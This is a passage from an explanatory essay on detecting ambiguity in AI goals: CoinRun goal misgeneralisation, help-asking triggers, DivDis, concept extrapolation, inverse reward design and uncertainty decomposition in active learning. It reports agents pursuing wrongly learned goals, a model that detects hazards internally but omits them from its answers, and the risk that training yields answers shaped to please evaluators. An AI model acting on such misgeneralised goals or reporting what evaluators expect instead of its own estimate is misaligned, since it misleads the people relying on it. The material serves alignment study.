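As a made-up example, suppose a level takes 100 steps, the agent asks for help on about 10 of them, and help matters only on the 10 steps before the coin. An agent that asks with probability 0.1 at every step has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, chance of asking at least once during those 10 steps, while an agent that makes all its requests at the wall never asks during them.

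In the earlier example of 1,000 choices, a perfect novelty detector caught more unsettled choices than random asking did. The action-based triggers in CoinRun, however, did worse than random asking, so the agent's uncertainty was a misleading guide to when it should ask. The triggers still did better than never asking, so a developer who made only that comparison would have judged them successful.

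### What the agent's features leave out

To see how much better a trigger could do, the researchers trained two policies on the test levels themselves. At each step, the policy decided whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. This isn't a practical method, since developers rarely have access to the conditions an agent will meet later. One policy received the raw image and the other received only the agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone, but they asked at very different times:

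| What the policy received | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Agent's own features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The policy with the raw image asked consistently when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy with the agent's features asked less often when a coin was present. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins happened to be on ledges, so this was a very good strategy for a policy with no information about the coin.

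The researchers think the agent's features do not capture the coin at all. This would make sense, because in training the coin gave the agent no information that the wall didn't. The agent could earn the full reward without a separate feature for coins, much as the classifier for aeroplanes, cats and trucks could tell those three apart without features that separate cats from dogs.

The evidence that the features contain no trace of the coin is indirect. A policy that does well by asking at ledges would gain little from using a faint trace, so its behaviour doesn't prove that there was none. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy would if the coin were invisible, so the coin had some effect on their behaviour. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is in view.

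If the diagnosis is right, changing the threshold or the formula won't help, because these features lack the information a trigger needs. The raw input contains that information, but a detector using it must pick out the one difference that matters from all the others, which Deep-SVDD failed to do with the coin.

### Missing skills and wrong goals

A larger comparison suggests that the problem with the features is not limited to the coin. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, YRC-Bench, and uses it to compare 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert. The tests covered 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks, with a score penalty for each use of the expert. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more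 sophisticated methods in several.

Danesh and colleagues also trained policies with access to the expert and the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's features or action probabilities. They infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not acquire helpful information about its own uncertainty in a form that is easy to extract.

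One YRC-Bench result seems to conflict with the mentor experiment. Triggers based on probabilities or logits significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep-SVDD did better when the coin was moved. A likely reason is that YRC-Bench mostly tests missing skills. Its version of CoinRun moves from easy levels to hard ones but does not relocate the coin, so the agent still has the right goal. An unfamiliar jump can lead the agent to assign similar probabilities to two actions, which these triggers can detect. In the game Climber, triggers based on logits did about as well as policies trained on the test levels. The two studies differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

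Shah and colleagues show the difference between the two failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated well and kept following the partner despite repeated penalties. Its input included the rewards it had received, so it had evidence that it was going wrong, but it didn't change course.

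### Firm preferences where training left the goal open

A task where nobody has specified what the agent should prefer is a closer parallel to an unsettled choice than CoinRun is. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Each agent learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and most then learned to seek another in a second stage of training. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never encountered. The training did not specify how to choose between objects in a new pair.

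For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the agent should choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of those pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The agents therefore had a largely consistent ranking of objects that nobody had asked them to rank. This accuracy doesn't measure how strong the preferences were, since choosing an object 55 times in 100 counts the same as choosing it every time.

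These rankings depended on the network and its training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, preferences from the first stage survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result significantly. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Neither choice was a mistake until someone specified what the agent was for. An assistant facing a choice that people have not settled may favour one option just as consistently, for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's values.

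### Considerations a language model represents but ignores

The CoinRun diagnosis may not carry over to language models. A model trained on a broad range of text has to predict what people write about privacy, consent and assisted dying, so it probably represents many considerations that a game-playing agent would never need. But a model can represent a consideration without acting on it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user. During the pandemic, it represents the user's preference for video calls but books a restaurant anyway.

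Experiments have found similar gaps. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small language model, on medical cases that physicians wrote and judged. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper subtracts these figures to get a 53-percentage-point gap, which is a little misleading because an AUROC is not a detection rate. Still, the model plainly contained much more information about the hazards than its answers conveyed.

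In the same study, another classifier could partly distinguish the hazards that the model would report from those it would miss, with an AUROC of 0.814. A trigger based on a model's internal activity might therefore succeed where the CoinRun triggers failed, but it would have to be trained on labeled examples. Physicians could say which cases were hazardous, but a trigger for unsettled choices would need examples that people had already identified as unsettled.

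Other tests suggest that a model may fail to act on a belief even when researchers can extract it or the model states it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the payoff a model could have earned by acting on its own beliefs with the payoff it actually earned. The model earned less than it could have, both when researchers read the beliefs from its internal activity and when the model had stated them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a grid world and found that editing their written reasoning strongly changed which actions they favoured. Editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive they would be had much less effect. These results show that finding a consideration inside a model is poor evidence that the model will act on it. However, the tasks have correct answers or measurable payoffs, so they don't show how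 often a model recognises that a choice is unsettled and fails to ask.

Training a model to ask more often can also go wrong. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 2021 language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression with two unknown variables. In each one, the model asked for the missing values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question, a goal that fitted every example. Current models would surely handle the sum, but a model that has only seen examples where asking was right could still learn to ask too much.

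Developers could instead train a model to report whether a request is contested, and have human evaluators check its reports. Another theorem from Friedl and colleagues covers the case where the evaluators are always right in training but would be wrong in some other conditions. If the training method does not favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce an agent that gives the answer the evaluators would give, rather than its own best estimate. Such a model would report no doubt about the parent's request if the evaluators would have overlooked the teenager's privacy, even if the model had enough information to recognise the dispute.

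## Ambiguity as disagreement between interpretations that fit the data

Anna's agent and Ben's agent ended up with the same network, but a developer could keep both goals as candidates. The goals call for different moves once the coin is in the middle. A system could detect this disagreement and ask about it without knowing which goal is right.

More generally, let H be the set of interpretations that match the recorded verdict on every training case. Given a new choice x, the system asks a human if

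h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in H.

The test checks whether the interpretations agree about x, regardless of how unusual x looks or how confident any one interpretation is. They may all agree about a very strange choice and disagree about an ordinary-looking one.

According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), trained models that do equally well on data like their training data often behave very differently in real use.

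### The visiting pilot

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a paragliding event where people had to distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a valid licence. The group could fit the newcomer into their categories without much trouble, but they had to choose between several sensible ways of doing so.

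A commenter turned the story into a learning problem. Suppose every pilot in the training data had both a licence and experience, or had neither. At least four rules for who may fly then fit the data perfectly:

| Pilot | Needs a licence | Needs experience | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed and experienced (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither (in training) | No | No | No | No |
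| Experienced, unlicensed (the visitor) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Licensed beginner | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Many pilots in the training data were experienced and many were unlicensed, so a detector that checked one feature at a time would not flag the visitor. A score that accounts for how features vary together, such as the Mahalanobis distance, could flag the combination of experience and no license. But it could equally flag a licensed, experienced pilot who was the first to pair a green helmet with a red wing. All four rules let that pilot fly, so there is no disagreement to ask about.

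The table also shows that one answer may not be enough. If the organisers let the visitor fly, "needs experience" and "needs either" both remain, and they give different results for the licensed beginner. A system that had kept only the first two rules would have only "needs experience" left, and would turn the beginner away without asking. The organisers might also give an answer that fits none of the columns, such as letting the visitor fly for one day with an instructor watching.

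### From tanks to willing servants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, called this problem *inductive ambiguity*. He contributed to the reference site Arbital, whose page *Identifying ambiguous inductions* introduces the problem with an old story about a neural network that learned to spot tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks came from sunny days and all those without came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine. A person looking at the same photographs might have noticed both patterns and asked which one the developers meant.

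This differs from the usual way of choosing questions in machine learning, where the system asks about cases near its current boundary. A network that had learned to classify by brightness would show people images of medium brightness and ask whether they were tanks. The answers would refine a boundary based on brightness, which is the wrong concept. Arbital suggests several ways to find a second concept. One is to block out the concept the system has already learned and see whether it can learn a different one from the same data.

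Stuart Armstrong develops the idea further in his work on *concept extrapolation*. In the short primer *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), Franklin, Gorman, Armstrong and colleagues hold that almost all human concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. Their example is death. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to coincide, so people could define death by the heart alone. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Armstrong proposes that the system first generate the possible extensions of a concept, and that it or a human then choose among them.

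The second stage may not have a right answer. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong said some old concepts have one clear successor and others have several. "Temperature", for instance, now means both a quantity in physics and how hot something feels. He has also asked what the right extension of "liberty" would be.

Armstrong's favourite moral example is a humanoid species genetically engineered to want very strongly to be slaves, but not to enjoy it. People who badly want a job usually benefit from it, and nobody designed them to want it. "Give people what they want", "give people lives they enjoy" and "never keep anyone as a slave" therefore lead to the same conclusions about most of the lives we know, but to different conclusions about these beings. Armstrong thinks people could develop values to deal with such a case, but that it would take some work.

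The interpretations also disagree about the heart transplant, yet hardly anyone thinks the surgeon has killed the patient. When interpretations disagree, the training cases leave the verdict open, but people's values may still make it clear.

### Staying close to the examples

A system could instead avoid the problem by not generalizing far beyond what it has seen. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* describes a simple rule that includes as few things as possible in the concept. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set of numbers, and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers", "prime numbers" and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" all fit these examples, and the last is the most conservative.

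| New number | Odd | Prime | Prime, from 3 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 23 | Yes | Yes | No |

A system that compared "odd" with "prime" would ask about 9 and accept 23. The conservative rule rejects both numbers. It rejects 23 only because the number lies beyond the examples, so the rule is still partly a novelty detector.

That can be an advantage. The page gives the example of an AI asked to make a burrito after being shown five burritos and five other things. Nobody thought to include a burrito containing botulinum toxin or ricin among the bad examples. A boundary drawn tightly around the good examples might exclude every poison without anyone having to list them. The system could also flag any unusual step in its plan for a person to check. This is a sensible default for settled choices where a false "yes" would be disastrous, such as the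 new poison in the reservoir. But the system would also flag the orange mug, and it has no way to tell the mug apart from the engineered servants.

### Training predictors to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) later turned blocking out a learned concept and looking for another into an algorithm. The paper starts with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and both would label every photograph correctly. Labeling a single photograph of a cow in a desert would show which classifier the developers want.

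Ordinary training rarely finds both classifiers. Networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that works, and several networks trained separately tend to learn the same one. Lee and colleagues therefore train one network with several outputs, or *heads*, using labelled photographs and a second, unlabelled set from the conditions where the network will be used. Their method, DivDis, minimises

Σᵢ error(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

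The first term is each head's error on the labelled data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps in predicting the other's. The last term penalises trivial solutions, such as a head that calls every unlabelled photograph a cow. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible could produce two heads that rely on the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled data contains equal numbers of the four kinds of pilot. A head that goes by licence and a head that goes by experience disagree about half of them, and neither answer helps you guess the other, so their mutual information is 0. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the licence head disagrees about all of them, but it still relies only on the licence. Its mutual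 information with the licence head is log 2, or about 0.69, the same as for an exact copy, so the penalty rules out the opposite head and the copy equally.

In the second stage, DivDis finds the unlabelled cases on which the heads differ most, obtains labels for a few of them, and keeps the head that predicts those labels most accurately.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of water birds and land birds. In training, every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. DivDis with two heads got 82.4 per cent right, and an ordinary pair of networks got 34.8 per cent. Letting the ordinary pair use the second stage raised its score only to 36.0 per cent, since a question can't help much if both networks have made the same mistake.

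On the same task, and on a similar one with photographs of faces, four labels from the new conditions were enough for the method to beat two others that retrained on 128 labels. It was less impressive on the original version of the face data, where it scored 55.0 per cent on the worst group. The best rival scored 81.1 per cent when its developers could tune it using group labels, but only 40.6 per cent when they couldn't. Lee and colleagues at Stanford were testing their own method, with support from Google, Apple and Open Philanthropy, among others.

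DivDis relies heavily on the unlabelled data. If those data include no pilots with a licence but no experience, or with experience but no licence, DivDis cannot separate the two heads. No such data exist for engineered servants, so somebody would have to imagine the cases. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that methods of this type are very sensitive to the choice of unlabelled data and to the network's design and pretraining, and that adding more heads does not fix this.

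### One question about the goal

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the agent that ran past the coin. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore, without rewards, 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. The ACE algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

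A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the candidate rewards. Another version could show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate, ask which was right, and then train further on the chosen reward. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple rule that always heads right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
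| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent after one human answer | 71.70% |

An agent that always moves right picks up over half the coins by accident, so the gain over that rule is more informative than the raw score. The gain was 3.63 percentage points for the standard agent and 16.20 for the one that used a human answer. The second agent still misses more than a quarter of the coins, so the paper's subtitle overstates the result when it calls the problem solved. Armstrong and one of his co-authors, Rebecca Gorman, were at Aligned AI, which works on concept extrapolation. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

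Even so, this is a better kind of question than the ones in the mentor experiment, where the agent asked for its next move, usually at the wrong moment. Here the agent asks what the goal is once, before the game starts, so it doesn't have to decide when to ask.

The prudent agent does well without asking because it can both get the coin and reach the end of the level. Averaging is less safe when the goals compete. For example, an AI trained on videos of happy people could have two candidate goals, making people happy or making videos of happy people. It has 100 units of resources, and each unit can make either one person happy or 1,000 videos. An agent that maximises the average of the two goals spends everything on videos, because their numbers are bigger. This is the same problem of incomparable scales that affected the canteen's choice.

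Armstrong has also suggested adding the logarithms of the two scores. If a is the number of units spent on people, the agent then maximises

log(a) + log(1,000 × (100 − a)),

which is greatest at a = 50. Counting videos in thousands only changes the total by a constant, so the choice of units no longer matters. The agent still wastes half the resources on videos that nobody wanted, and one question to a human would have prevented that.

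### A stated reward as evidence

Developers sometimes write a reward by hand, and even then it may not be the one they want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley proposed that an agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. Let w̃ be the stated reward and w a candidate for the intended one. By Bayes' rule,

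P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w).

The method assumes that designers usually write a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. P(w̃ | w) is therefore higher when an agent that optimised w̃ in the training environment would do well according to w.

Suppose a designer had only grass and dirt paths in mind, and the robot later encounters lava. Training included no lava, so the value of lava didn't affect how well the stated reward worked there, and the robot is still as unsure about lava as it was at the start. If it plans cautiously, judging each route by how badly it could turn out under the plausible rewards, it avoids the lava. In the researchers' tests in small grid worlds, this caution helped agents avoid lava that the stated reward did not warn them about.

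The robot would also avoid a harmless carpet if training had included no carpets, so the method still responds to novelty. But the same calculation can also detect the ambiguity in the pilot case. Suppose letting someone fly is worth w_L if they have a licence, plus w_E if they have experience, minus 1 for the risk. In training the two features always occur together, so the data can show at most that w_L + w_E is about 2. The visitor has only experience. Letting them fly is worth −1 if the licence carries all the value, 0 if the two share it equally, and +1 if experience carries it all. A cautious agent refuses, but if it can ask, it should do that instead.

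### Some pair always disagrees

The table of pilots included only the four rules that seemed sensible. The commenter who set up the problem pointed out that if the pilots who couldn't fly were named John, Sarah and Kelly, the rule "anyone not called John, Sarah or Kelly" fits the data as well.

There is no limit to the number of rules that fit the training data. For any rule h that fits and any new case x, there is another rule h′ that is the same as h except that it gives the opposite verdict on x. Since x is not in the training data, h′ fits just as well. If H contains every rule that fits, the system therefore asks about every case outside its training data, and the test is again a test for novelty.

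Armstrong encountered a mild version of this in very simple images, each showing a handwritten digit above a copy of itself. Any curve of either digit could decide the label, which gives hundreds of candidate features, but people see just the top digit and the bottom one. Armstrong told AXRP that seeing "only two" features is a human judgement about which features are important.

So somebody has to choose the reasonable interpretations, and *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that this choice already requires knowledge of human values. In the discussion below the post, its defender imagines a robot surgeon whose plan would turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because it could not digest any food on Earth. The same change would not harm a diamond, and moving or rotating either one is harmless. A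 system can't learn from geometry that mirroring matters for dogs but not for diamonds, because that depends on what people want from each.

The post argues for its conclusion with a thought experiment about a method that learns from factual questions people can easily answer, never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and correctly answers "yes" in at least one case beyond those it learned from. Repeatedly adding such cases to the training data and rerunning the method may eventually lead to situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts, and how they revised them would depend on their goals. The training data held no information about goals, so it is unclear where the method would get it. A method that stopped in time would need the same information, because it would have to recognise the situations that call for a revision. The post does not claim to have proved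 that such a method is impossible. Several commenters replied that repeating the process cannot create information that the original data lacked.

### What could narrow the list

One reply, made by the post's own defender, is that the same objection would rule out learning to tell cats from dogs from labelled photographs. Other rules always fit the photographs, yet networks do learn the distinction. A commenter on *How are you dealing with ontology identification* adds that every working method gets around some impossibility theorem, and doubts that thinking about such theorems is very useful. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing can be learned. But people could tell cats from dogs long before any network learned to, and no one has yet drawn a comparable line for the engineered servants.

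Another reply is to give the interpretations weights. A commenter on Arbital suggested a probability distribution over what "burrito" means, but admitted that this depends on having a good distribution. Suppose the pilot rules have weights of 0.4 for a licence, 0.3 for experience, 0.2 for both and 0.0999 for either, which leaves 0.0001 for the rule about names. The rules that let the visitor fly have a total weight of 0.4, so the system should ask. If a licensed, experienced pilot called Kelly turns up, only the rule about names forbids the flight. The interpretations still disagree, but the system can ignore the disagreement because that rule has so little weight.

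A preference for simple rules is not enough to set the weights, since a rule that detects brightness is simpler than one that detects tanks. Unlabelled data helps by showing which features sometimes appear without each other, though it does not show which of them matter.

The most promising source is probably a model already trained on a great deal of human writing. That writing contains many reasons for wanting pilots to have licences or experience, and hardly any for caring what they are called. The objection is partly right, because information about human values does enter through the earlier training. But the system needs less of it than the objection suggests, because it only has to identify the considerations people might raise and can leave people to weigh them. The organisers could see that licences and experience both mattered before they knew what to do about the visitor.

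A commenter on Arbital made a similar point years ago, arguing that a fairly sophisticated reasoner could predict what people would say about two rival classifications, and that the difficulty is getting the system to care about the answer. The response was that we can't assume this ability in a system that is still learning what a "user" is or what a user wants. Today's language models can easily list considerations for and against letting the visitor fly, so the commenter was right about the ability, but the list may still be incomplete. If nobody has written about a consideration, it may be missing from every interpretation the model generates, and the interpretations will then all agree. A model may also list a consideration and not act on it, like the scheduling assistant that booked a restaurant during the pandemic.

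Christiano (2016), discussing the burrito example, considered two approaches. One is to hope that an AI will extend a concept as people intend, and the other is to define the concept by a checking process that people can run. He felt hopeless about the first. The second may work for burritos, but no such process can reveal the right answer to a choice that people's values leave open.

Sometimes the system can avoid the disputed cases. In the discussion of the pilot post, one commenter proposed that a system guarding a diamond could answer "ambiguous" if a plan would take the diamond apart and rebuild it, and then choose a plan that plainly keeps it safe. Similarly, the organisers could offer the visitor a tandem flight with a licensed, experienced pilot in control, which all four rules allow. The child of the dying mother has no such option, because delaying the decision has the same effect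 as refusing.

### When the data already contain an answer

Even with a perfect list of interpretations, this method can't detect ambiguity in cases the data already cover, because every interpretation in H matches the recorded verdicts. If the recorded verdict on the dying mother's request is "refuse", every interpretation gives that verdict and the system doesn't ask. In the example of 1,000 choices, 45 of the 55 unsettled choices were familiar. If the data include a verdict for each of them, the method misses all 45. It can catch at most the 10 novel ones, as the perfect novelty detector did, though it should ask far fewer than 90 needless questions.

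Whether a parent's request for a summary of a teenager's messages is ambiguous depends on the training data. If the assistant summarised only users' own messages in training, both of its candidate goals fit the data but call for different responses to the parent. If the data contain many similar requests from parents, all marked "comply", the goal that protects privacy no longer fits, and the request is no longer ambiguous.

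| Case | Do the interpretations disagree? | Do people's values settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cow in a desert | Yes | Yes |
| A heart transplant | Yes | Yes |
| Beings engineered to want slavery | Yes | No |
| An orange mug | No | Yes |
| The dying mother, with "refuse" in the data | No | No |

The cow and the engineered beings produce the same signal, and DivDis would handle them the same way. It would request a label, treat it as correct and discard the interpretations that conflict with it. That is the right procedure for the cow, but for the engineered beings it would turn one person's answer into the rule for every later case.

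## Lack of data and lack of agreement as separate signals

A system could learn to predict how people are divided over the engineered beings, instead of turning one person's answer into a rule. For each choice, it would estimate how likely a randomly chosen person is to approve, and an estimate near 50 per cent would suggest that the choice is contested.

A system that predicts human judgements can arrive at an estimate of 50 per cent approval in two ways. It may have thousands of votes on the question, half of them in favour, or it may have no relevant votes and be hedging between "nearly everyone approves" and "nearly everyone objects". The divided votes reflect *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is variation in the answers that remains however much data of the same kind the system collects. The hedging reflects *epistemic uncertainty*, in this case doubt about how people are divided, which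 more data would remove.

### Splitting the total

With logarithms to base 2, entropy comes out in bits. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit when both replies are equally likely and 0 when the reply is certain. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) proposed choosing questions by a quantity that separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

I(θ; Y | D) = H(Y | D) − E[H(Y | θ, D)].

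Y is the answer a person would give, D is the data so far, and θ is the parameters of one candidate model of how people answer. H(Y | D) is the total entropy, which is the entropy of the candidates' average prediction, with more weight on candidates that D makes more plausible. H(Y | θ, D) is the entropy of a single candidate's prediction, and E averages it over the candidates with the same weights. Subtracting this average from the total entropy gives the *information gain*, I(θ; Y | D), which is how much one person's answer would reveal on average about which candidate is right. In the usual interpretation, given in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), information gain measures epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the single candidates' predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty.

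Nobody can average over every possible neural network, so researchers often train an *ensemble*, a handful of models that start from different random settings, and average over those. Here is what ten such models might predict about how many people approve of an option:

| Predictions | Total entropy | Average remaining entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten predict 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
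| Five predict 100%, five predict 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| All ten predict 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |
| Five predict 90%, five predict 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The dying mother's request could produce the 50 per cent row if the data include many individual votes, evenly split. All the models would then predict the same split, so one more vote would add no new information.

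The 100 and 0 per cent row fits a system that has just started work in a town where the residents have agreed on a closing time for parties. The system has no data on whether they chose eleven o'clock or midnight, so half the models predict that everyone accepts noise at 11.30 and half predict that nobody does. One resident's answer would be enough to show which half is right.

The 99 per cent row fits the decision to keep a new poison out of the reservoir. The total entropy is low no matter how new the poison is, so the system has no reason to ask. In the last row, people are somewhat divided, and the system also lacks the data to tell which side is larger.

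High information gain is a reason to ask people what they think, while high remaining entropy is a reason to find out who should decide. Remaining entropy, unlike a novelty score, could also identify familiar choices that are still unsettled, if people are divided on them and developers have stored the individual votes. But it would also flag disputes in which one side is simply wrong.

### Why a learner passes over contested questions

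In *active learning*, a system chooses which questions to ask while it is still learning. If it chooses the question with the highest information gain, it will ask about the party rather than the dying mother, even though the total entropy is 1 bit for both.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) presents this preference as an advantage. Its robots learn what a user wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. A popular earlier method, *volume removal*, chooses the questions expected to rule out the most candidate preferences. To learn how fast to reach for a plate, a robot using volume removal may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which most people couldn't tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method, although the answer would be useless.

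Information gain can be written as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. A question that asks the person to choose between two identical movements scores zero, because the robot and the person are equally uncertain. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

Fifteen people tested the methods in simulations, and twelve tested them with a Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They found the information-gain questions easier in every setting (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks where the researchers compared the final behaviour, people also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions (p < 0.05). The information-gain method relies on a model of how people choose, and Bıyık and colleagues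 acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits the results.

The robot also subtracts the cost of each question from its expected information gain, and stops asking when even the best question has a negative total. If it already predicts that people will divide evenly, asking one more person has an expected gain of zero, so it won't ask if the question has any cost. Such a robot could stop asking once it had learned how people were divided, even though their disputes were unresolved.

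This does no harm for the plate, because a user who can't tell two speeds apart will accept either. But a prediction of 50 per cent can result both when people don't care which option the system takes and when they care intensely but disagree. Entropy doesn't measure how much an answer matters, which value of information is partly meant to capture.

Other criteria treat close calls differently. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) asks people to compare responses that are nearly tied, on the grounds that the most ambiguous pairs are informative. This would bring more contested questions to people, but their answers would still train a reward model, and there might be nobody with the authority to settle the dispute.

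A common shortcut also blurs the distinction. It scores a question as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour one option. The score is 0.25 if half the models give that option a 100 per cent chance and half give it 0, but it is the same if half give it 51 per cent and half give it 49, when the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared the shortcut with information gain. With ensembles, the shortcut led to better behaviour on three of the five main tasks and information gain on the other two. The labels in these tests came from one fixed reward function, so no question was contested and the results don't show which score would handle disagreement better.

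Choosing questions may also help less with real people. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced preferences, no method did better by choosing its questions than by asking at random. They all predicted the human answers rather poorly, so it is hard to say whether disagreement was the cause.

### Ignorance that looks like disagreement

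Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found several incoherencies in these two measures and questioned adding them to get a total. One problem, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises it, is that information gain is not highest when the system is completely ignorant. Suppose the models' predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so the system has no information about how people are divided. The total entropy is 1 bit, but the information gain is only about 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric, although the system has no evidence that anyone disagrees.

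*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) replies that requirements of this kind really constrain the choice of loss function, the rule that penalises wrong predictions. A simpler defence is that information gain measures what one answer would reveal, and one answer reveals little about whether the division is 40 to 60 or 60 to 40. A hundred answers would reveal much more. The formula is therefore right about the next answer, but determining whether a choice is contested requires knowing how well the division has been measured.

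The size of the gain also depends on where the predictions lie. If half the models predict 45 per cent and half predict 55 per cent, the gain is about 0.007 bits. If half predict 1 per cent and half predict 11 per cent, the gap between predictions is the same, but the gain is about 0.037 bits. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* instead uses the variance of the predictions, which is the same in both cases.

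Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects to the phrase "more data" and distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere removes. Suppose an assistant collects votes only on whether it may summarise users' own messages, and these votes carry no information about what people think of summarising a teenager's messages. A million more of these votes would not change the assistant's uncertainty about the teenager's messages, while a few votes on that question could remove most of it. A system that responds to high information gain by collecting more of its usual data may therefore learn nothing useful.

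### Ensembles that share a mistake

An ensemble measures lack of data only if its members make different predictions when data is lacking, but they may all make the same one.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people in half of all towns approve of some practice, and 10 per cent approve in the other half. The system has learned these rates but cannot determine which kind of town it is in. A good ensemble would match the last row of the table, with five models at 90 per cent, five at 10 per cent and an information gain of 0.53 bits.

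Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on an abstract version of this problem. The information gain implied by the networks' disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, although the correct figure was 0.53 bits throughout. Training had brought every network close to 50 per cent, the best single prediction for an unknown town, so the ensemble's output was almost the same as it would be for a town known to be evenly divided.

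Checking the predictions against the votes wouldn't expose the mistake, because about half of the people across many unknown towns approve, and a prediction of 50 per cent is therefore accurate on average. Young's proof of this collapse assumes that each network trains across many versions of the problem and reaches the best possible prediction. Young also shows, in a simple linear case, that when models fit a single dataset perfectly, their disagreement depends on how widely their starting settings vary, so it can be too large as well as too small.

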